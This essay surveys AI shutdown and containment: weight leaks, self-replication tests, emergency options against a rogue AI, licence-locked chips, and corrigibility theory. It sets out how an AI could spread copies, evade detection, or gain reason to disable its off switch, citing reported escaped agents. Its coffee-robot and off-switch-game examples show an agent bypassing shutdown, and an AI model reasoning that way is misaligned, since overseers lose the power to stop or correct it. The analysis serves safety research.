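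A local cutoff may also come too late. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. An employee can still unplug the original machine, but by then the agent may also be working elsewhere.

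### What refineries, reactors and trading firms do differently

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has "one big switch", but that for AI such a switch is still "more of an aspiration than a reality". Industrial switches work well largely because engineers design the whole plant around them. The engineers know the plant's boundaries and what condition it should be in after a shutdown, and they test the switch regularly.

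An oil refinery's emergency system usually has its own sensors and controllers, separate from those that run the plant. If the pressure in a vessel rises too high, the system shuts a valve to stop more material entering, without waiting for a manager. Engineers often fit the valve with a spring that closes it if the power fails, so a broken control leaves the plant stopped. They also test the sensors and valves on a schedule. Cloud services have almost the opposite design, since they move work to another machine when one fails.

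Nuclear reactors have a similarly strong off switch. In many designs, electromagnets hold control rods above the core, and cutting the current drops the rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. But stopping the reaction isn't enough to make the reactor safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output, and must still be cooled. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then disabled most of the backup power for cooling, and three cores melted.

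Automated trading is closer to AI because it is fast, runs on software and acts on markets that no single firm controls. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff had access to all the machines but did not know which part was at fault. In trying to fix it, they removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse.

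European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. It does not cancel completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever its software has bought. American stock exchanges automatically pause all trading for 15 minutes if a main share index falls 7% early enough in the day. This threshold is set in advance, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether a 7% fall is serious. By contrast, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response.

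AI services meet the safe-state condition only in some uses. If a company switches off a chatbot that answers questions about holidays, customers can wait or ask a person. But if an AI system manages hospital supplies or balances an electricity network, something has to take over when it is switched off. Operators have to create that safe state, perhaps by keeping simpler software ready or employing enough trained staff to do the work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks.

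A model that only answers questions on its owner's servers is the easiest to contain. An agent with internet access is much harder to contain because it may start programs on computers its operator doesn't know about. Operators can partly contain such an agent by limiting it to a short list of permitted sites and giving it credentials that soon expire, but these restrictions make it less useful.

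Regular testing is the condition that companies could meet most quickly. Engineers already practise moving work between servers, but that tests whether they can keep a service running, not whether they can stop it everywhere. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear procedures for escalating an emergency and hold regular exercises. They also warn that models, unlike the pressure in a refinery, may behave differently in tests. An exercise can show that staff have the right telephone numbers and that the switch works on a cooperative system, but it is weaker evidence that the switch would work on a system trying to evade shutdown.

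A benefits agency could meet all three conditions fairly cheaply. It could confine its AI system to one set of machines and one database, arrange for payments to continue unchanged whenever the system is off, and switch it off without notice for one day every few months. If officials could not keep up with new claims that day, the agency would find out while it could still turn the system back on.

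## Copies beyond the operator's reach, and locks built into chips

A benefits agency that confines its AI system to one set of machines can switch that system off, but it cannot switch off a copy of the model on someone else's computer. The developer cannot either, because the model runs without contacting the developer.

### Published and stolen weights

Developers sometimes create such copies on purpose by publishing a model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who does this permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards, and those on recent open-weight models barely hindered AISI's own tests.

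Many users want a model that nobody can withdraw. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and the provider cannot change or retire it. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

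Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies. That leak was public, but a spy agency that stole a frontier model would keep the theft secret, and the developer might never learn that a second copy existed.

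### What a copy needs to run

Hardware is the main practical limit on a copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. These take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte portable drive.

AMD (2026), a chip company, ran the model on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. Each chip holds about 205 gigabytes of weights, slightly more than an eighth of the file because every chip needs its own copy of some parts. The working memory for one text of about a million tokens (words or fragments of words) adds 15 gigabytes, bringing the total to about 220 of the 309 gigabytes each chip can hold.

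One server is therefore enough to run the model, though perhaps slowly. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service, which would be eight such servers.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for each weight in use and each token of training text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a tenth of the MI355X's advertised peak, AMD's single server would need about 74 years. Finishing in three months would take about 300 servers, not counting experiments and failed attempts.

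Smaller models can run on much less than one server. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

### How far open-weight models trail

The leading closed models are still better than any model people can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI says the May gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

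Other measures give longer lags. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for the same skills was 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

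The lag limits what a developer's off switch can achieve. Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw a closed model in January because it is too good at breaking into hospital networks. With a lag of six months, anyone could download a similarly skilled model in July, and the government could not have that one withdrawn. The order would give hospitals six months to repair their systems, which would help only if they used the time.

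The past lag between closed and open models may not continue. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. Companies might also stop publishing the weights of their best models. But downloadable models can already do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

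### Whether a model could sustain copies of itself

An AI agent might also spread without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision.

Two 2025 evaluations of whether AI models can copy themselves had differing results. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested about thirty models from eight families, and about a third started a working copy. AISI's RepliBench split the problem into 20 kinds of task. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20, but on the hardest versions of only 9. Models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

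*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the first evaluation as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither evaluation tested whether a model could sustain itself through a realistic series of challenges, such as finding resources, avoiding detection and acquiring more computers.

The models in those evaluations are now old. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that open-weight models could break into a simple target and install copies of themselves there, and that frontier models succeeded substantially more often. Outside a test, a closed frontier model would also have to get its own weights out of the developer's data centre, and then find much more hardware than most break-ins would provide. Sending a file the size of Kimi K3's weights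 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, which gives the developer some time to notice.

Making a copy is also easier than keeping a population of copies going. Suppose each copy makes a new one every 20 days on average, and defenders remove each copy after 10 days. Each copy then makes an average of 0.5 new ones before it is removed, so 100 copies become 50, then 25, and eventually die out. If defenders need 30 days, the average rises to 1.5, and 100 copies become 150, then 225. The 2025 evaluations measured neither the rate of copying nor the time to removal under real conditions.

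In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require a level of integration and robustness "beyond current systems". That was five months before the Hugging Face incident, and developers have released much stronger models since. The evidence now supports the narrower conclusion that nobody has shown a model sustaining copies of itself against determined defenders.

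### Three ways to act on the whole world at once

If copies did spread to machines that nobody could list, governments might consider measures that affect every machine. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It considers them as responses to an AI system that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, because a lesser threat would not justify the damage they would cause.

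The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can burn out electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then the data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold. The electricity grid is more exposed. People could lose the power and communications they needed to fight the AI system, while the system restored itself from backups. The explosions would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear states, which might launch their own attack in response.

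Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating, at the cost of disrupting finance, traffic control and public safety. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing.** The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing routes to one another. Washington would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names.** The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. This makes it the more practical target. But many computers store addresses locally, so most lookups would work for about another day, and an AI system could use the numbers directly.
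- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Cutting the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain.

After any of these, people would still have to find and erase the copies, and would have to organise this without the internet.

The third measure is to release other AI programs. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another would hunt down the rogue system's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two measures, although nobody has built them. A hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power. But tight human control may leave a hunter too limited to win, and giving it enough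 freedom to win may turn it into a second rogue system. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but admits that the rogue system might find it and use it against them.

Vermeer's estimates are rough, and he excluded anything that needs long negotiation with other countries. He concludes that arrangements made before a crisis could create better options, and that the lack of good ones makes prevention more important.

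### How a chip licence would work

One such arrangement would be to build the switch into the chips. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. A simple version could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key, different for every chip, in a protected part of the chip. It also stores a public key that belongs to a licensing authority.
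2. The authority issues a licence for that one chip, valid for perhaps 30 days, and signs it with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the expiry date. The public key lets it recognise a genuine signature but does not let anyone forge one.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner asks for a new one. The authority can first check who has the chip and where it is.
5. If no renewal arrives, the chip stops or slows down sharply.

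The chip also needs a tamper-proof clock, or a count of the work it has done, because otherwise its owner could set the date back.

Unlike an ordinary kill switch, the lock can stop a chip without sending it a message. A rogue system that cut its own network connection would block a command to stop, but it would also block the renewal it needed to keep running. The lock works like the refinery valve that a spring closes when the power fails.

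It is hard to choose a licence length that stops chips quickly without letting a brief fault at the authority stop them too. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authority stopped issuing renewals. That is fast enough to make smuggled chips a poor investment but much too slow for an emergency. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that a message might have to arrive every minute. That would be fast enough, but a two-minute fault at the authority could then stop every AI chip in the world.

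A licence also controls a chip rather than a particular model, so the authority would have to know which chips the rogue copy was using or else stop many chips that were not running it.

### What the technology and the law have reached

Similar locks are already common in consumer products, such as phones that stay locked after a theft until the owner signs in. For AI chips, engineers have made the most progress on checking location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips of a method that times the chip's reply to a signal. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the speed of light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, counting both directions, is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is roughly where it should be. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because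 a slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is.

Representative Bill Foster, the American politician most involved, originally planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported in May 2025. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven others introduced that month, would require makers to verify where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

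The act does not require chips to have a lock. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the act requires a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that a draft of the bill left the idea of slowing chips down for later study.

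Even the location check may be optional, because the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which covers only chips that go abroad.

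By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum partly to fresh criticism of Nvidia's chief executive. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text, published on 8 December, includes all three bills and still needs final votes in both chambers.

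### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch is a permanent weakness, because hackers and hostile states will look for a way to use it. His example was the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to listen in. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

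The objection is serious for a licence lock. Anyone who took the licensing authority offline for long enough could stop hospitals, banks and power companies that use AI. Anyone who stole the private key could issue licences to whomever they liked, which would give a rogue AI system a strong reason to steal it.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires no such switch. This is a good defense of the bill, but it also means the act would do very little to stop a dangerous AI system, because a location check can show that a chip has gone missing but can't stop it from working.

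There are better answers to Nvidia's worry about the lock itself. Modern AI chips already accept software updates that carry the manufacturer's signature, so Nvidia has to guard keys that a thief could use to do great damage. Designers could also reduce the risk of theft by giving keys to five organisations and requiring any three to sign. If each has an independent 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single holder. The risk is higher if all five use the same software, because one flaw could then expose every key.

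There is a separate dispute about whether the technology is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the remark. The remark was also about tracking, which is easier than building a lock that must withstand an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

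### Chips outside the scheme

A lock would not affect chips that companies had already sold, unless the owners installed an update that added one. Honest owners might install it, but smugglers would not. The old chips' share of the world's AI computing power would shrink over time. If the total doubled every year, they would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. That decline would help a great deal in controlling training, which needs hundreds of servers in one place, but much less against a rogue copy, which might need only one old server.

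Other countries are a more lasting problem. Chinese companies make their own AI chips, and an American law cannot put a lock in them. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China opposes the three bills. Locks might also increase foreign governments' demand for unlocked chips, if those governments suspect that Washington would use a lock in a trade dispute or a war.

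An international authority might get around this, since no government gains from a rogue AI system. But if renewals needed both American and Chinese signatures, either country could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, either country could keep its own chips running over the other's objection, including the chips that held the rogue copy.

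## Whether an AI system would have reason to accept being switched off

An AI system can have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to live, because it cannot finish its task once it has stopped. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without interfering. Since about 2015 they have tried to work out mathematically what would make a system corrigible, but each of the main proposals either fails in some cases or depends on an assumption that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

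### The argument from unfinished work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the basic argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in 2012. Some intermediate goals, such as getting resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals may all pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes self-preservation as perhaps its most obvious example. "Goal" and "preference" here refer to how a system chooses between actions, not to whether it has feelings.

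Suppose a coffee robot has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee if it keeps running, and a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 85.5% of the time. If it disables the switch first, the delay lowers its chance of success to 93%, still above 85.5%. A robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch. If disabling the switch took so long that the chance fell to 80%, it would leave the switch alone.

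The argument makes several assumptions:

- The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal.
- The goal needs the system to keep running for a while, and nobody else would finish the job.
- The system knows about the switch and can affect it.
- Interfering gains more than it costs.
- Nothing else the system values, such as obeying its operator, outweighs the gain.

Critics mostly attack the last two. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that if an agent's desires were picked at random, instrumental convergence would bias its choices but not guarantee any of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an early shutdown is by definition a loss when a goal takes time to achieve. But the paper concedes that this yields "an incentive, not a prediction", because the argument doesn't establish how large the loss is compared with everything else.

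Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could serve one of these goals and damage another. He also argues that showing a system would cause a catastrophe takes much stronger premises than showing it would resist shutdown, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals the system might have.

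These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that it is unlikely, particularly as the instrumental argument describes only one way it could arise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people could deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. Some would do so because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others because they would like a more human companion.

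### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It has one possible action, which it can take at once without consulting the person. It can also switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch.

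Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which is true. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
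| Defer to a person who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. A person who errs at rate e stops a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability e. The expected value of deferring is therefore 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better by bypassing the person.

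The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. Let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to someone who errs 30% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

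A robot that is completely certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a person, because the person's decision gives it no new information. If the robot knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and also 10 by deferring to a person who never errs. If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring yields only 9 on average.

For the same reason, the robot must believe that the person presses the switch because the action is bad. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever it was doing, waiting to see whether lightning struck would be worth 1, while acting at once would be worth 2.

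Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a system that thought its own judgement was much better than an adult's could bypass the adult for the same reason.

A more basic difficulty is that the game gives the robot the right aim from the start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting a system to pursue what a person really wants is a difficult open problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system is uncertain, as the game requires, but only about questions such as whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still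 resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the system also doubts the method its makers gave it for resolving that uncertainty.

### Mistaken people and hidden information

The original analysis assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed both assumptions. It treats a fallible person as a mixture of two perfectly consistent people, one who wants the best outcome and one who wants the worst. Deferring to the person is then worth the expected gain from the good actions they allow, minus the expected loss from the bad actions they allow.

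This lets the two kinds of mistake have different rates. In the example above, suppose a cautious supervisor wrongly stops 30% of good actions but wrongly allows only 5% of bad ones. Even with that many mistakes, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10, or 4, twice as much as acting at once.

Large losses matter even more. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −900. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 9, or 0.9. Deferring to someone who blocks 5% of good actions and allows 5% of bad ones is worth about 9. The robot is 99% sure that the action is good but still has a strong reason to ask, because the person will usually catch the rare disaster. A confident system can therefore have good reason to defer if it takes the possibility of disaster seriously and believes people can recognise one.

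Deferring also makes sense only if little value is lost while the robot waits for an answer. If the wait in the first example lost 5 units of value, deferring to a faultless person would be worth 1 and the robot would act at once. This is a serious limitation in uses such as cyber defence, where governments want AI because people are slow.

In all these versions the person knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where each side sees only part of the situation. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

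| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Saying yes would yield an average of −1 with version 1.0, so a person with that version says no, while a person with version 2.0 says yes because the average is +2. Since each version is equally likely, the result averages 1.

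The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is new, and says yes only on version 2.0. The four results are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. In the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the person's aims and the person makes no mistakes.

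Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The person can now screen the other type much better, but only if the assistant asks about that type alone.

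If the assistant can share everything it knows, it can always defer without loss. Communication is a less reliable way to secure deference when the assistant can share only part of what it knows, and Garber and colleagues show that letting it share more can also make it defer less.

These are small, artificial games with a single round, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The games are designed so that the person also benefits whenever the assistant bypasses the switch. But if the score leaves out something the person cares about, a system that knows more than its supervisor could use the same reasoning to bypass a shutdown that the supervisor was right to want.

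### Making a system indifferent to its button

Soares and colleagues instead set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should not try to prevent the button press or cause it. Any new system it builds should obey the button too.

A simple reward for shutting down cannot meet these requirements reliably. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 20, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm that frightens its operators. Adding penalties for deception doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has a reason to look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element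 to a toaster that burns bread.

Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the reward so that shutdown is always worth as much to the system as normal operation. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the system receives a correction of 7 after a shutdown. If the value of normal operation rises to 50, the correction rises to 47. The system then has no reason to give up any reward to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button.

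As a side effect, the correction makes the system plan as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the system is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take some extra work. The system will not do this work, however little is needed and however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown, because its plans ignore the possibility that someone presses the button.

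The system may also cause its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The system considers only the case where the button stays unpressed, which would then happen only if the coin landed heads, so it expects 10 from building the arm and builds it. In a more realistic setting, a system like this might take wild gambles and arrange for people to shut it down whenever it lost.

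Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they found the machinery problem harder. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports a newer method that, for any goal, meets four of the five requirements, and an extension for the remaining one, which concerns new systems.

Another approach is to give an AI system the goal of being shut down. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes keeping the system inside an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with a shutdown button just outside it. A system capable enough to break out would press the button at once, stopping itself and warning its developers before they built anything stronger. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong". Developers must anticipate every dangerous capability, and capabilities must not jump suddenly from harmless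 to dangerous. The system must actually have shutdown as its goal. People must also stop building stronger systems after the warning, which no AI design can guarantee.

### Learners that people interrupt

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, and they can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Suppose sorting earns 0.6 points and carrying earns 1, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Carrying then earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, which unintentionally teaches the robot to stay indoors.

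Their solution is to make the robot learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. Some methods already do this. In Q-learning, the robot estimates how good each action is by assuming that it will take the best available action next, even if a person forces it to do something else. A forced stop therefore doesn't count against going outside. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even a forced one, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action the robot would have chosen on its own.

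Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

The proof holds only if the button sometimes fails at random, though less and less often, because a robot that people always stop at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether their approach extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. Developers now use methods of this kind to train language models. A robot that ignores future interruptions also will not prepare for them, so if it were scheduled to shut down at 2 a.m. every night, it would not finish or hand over its work beforehand.

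*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that installing a kill switch is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. It says the newspapers' nickname for work on this problem, Google's "big red button", is misleading for that reason.

### Thornley's theorems and runs of different lengths

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can affect their own shutdown button. The first assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after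 a press.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the theorems expose a trade-off, because qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects to earn 1 unit a day from tomorrow for as long as it runs, and tampering would lower its chance of a permanent shutdown today by 10 percentage points. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its future is worth 1 unit and it will sacrifice up to 0.1 units to tamper. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, its future is worth 99 units and it will sacrifice up to 9.9.

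Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes the case people worry about, in which someone has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind defying it. The argument is persuasive if the agent cares about people to some extent, but it gives little reassurance about an agent whose training has gone badly wrong, which is the kind people would most need to stop.

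Thornley's first theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference either way. He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather earn £6 than £5 in a one-hour run, but has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run.

Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent indifferent between running for one hour to earn £5 and running for two hours to earn £5 would choose the two hours if they earned £6, and would then have a reason to prevent an earlier shutdown. An agent that lacks a preference still lacks one after the extra pound, much as someone who cannot choose between careers in law and music usually still cannot after the law firm offers slightly more money. If blocking the shutdown button costs £1, the agent ends up £1 poorer for any given running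 time, so it leaves the button alone.

Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others have trained simple agents that collect coins on a grid to behave in this way. The agents chose almost evenly between shorter and longer runs, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that choosing this way lowers performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that picks between them at random averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100.

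This drawback is real, but it arises only when the agent influences how long it runs, which is largely the decision people want to keep for themselves. An operator who wants the 100 coins can schedule a long run. The drawback would be harder to accept if the agent also neglected to charge its battery or avoid accidents.

*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different problem. The agent plans for each length of time it might run as though that length were certain. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it keeps running after a shutdown command, it gives that case full weight, so it may still not be corrigible.

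A stricter proposal is to rank obedience above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, argues that the loss from evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than any gain from the task, so that no amount of success could justify evasion. But Soares and colleagues had already warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs", because an agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that its switch still worked.

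### Whether language models fit the argument

Most of this theory describes an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed goal, and today's language models are not obviously like that. Developers train them to predict text, then adjust their behaviour with feedback and practice on tasks. Nobody writes down a goal for the model to maximise, and the goal it appears to pursue can change with its instructions. A proof about an ideal maximiser may therefore be of little use in predicting what a language model will do.

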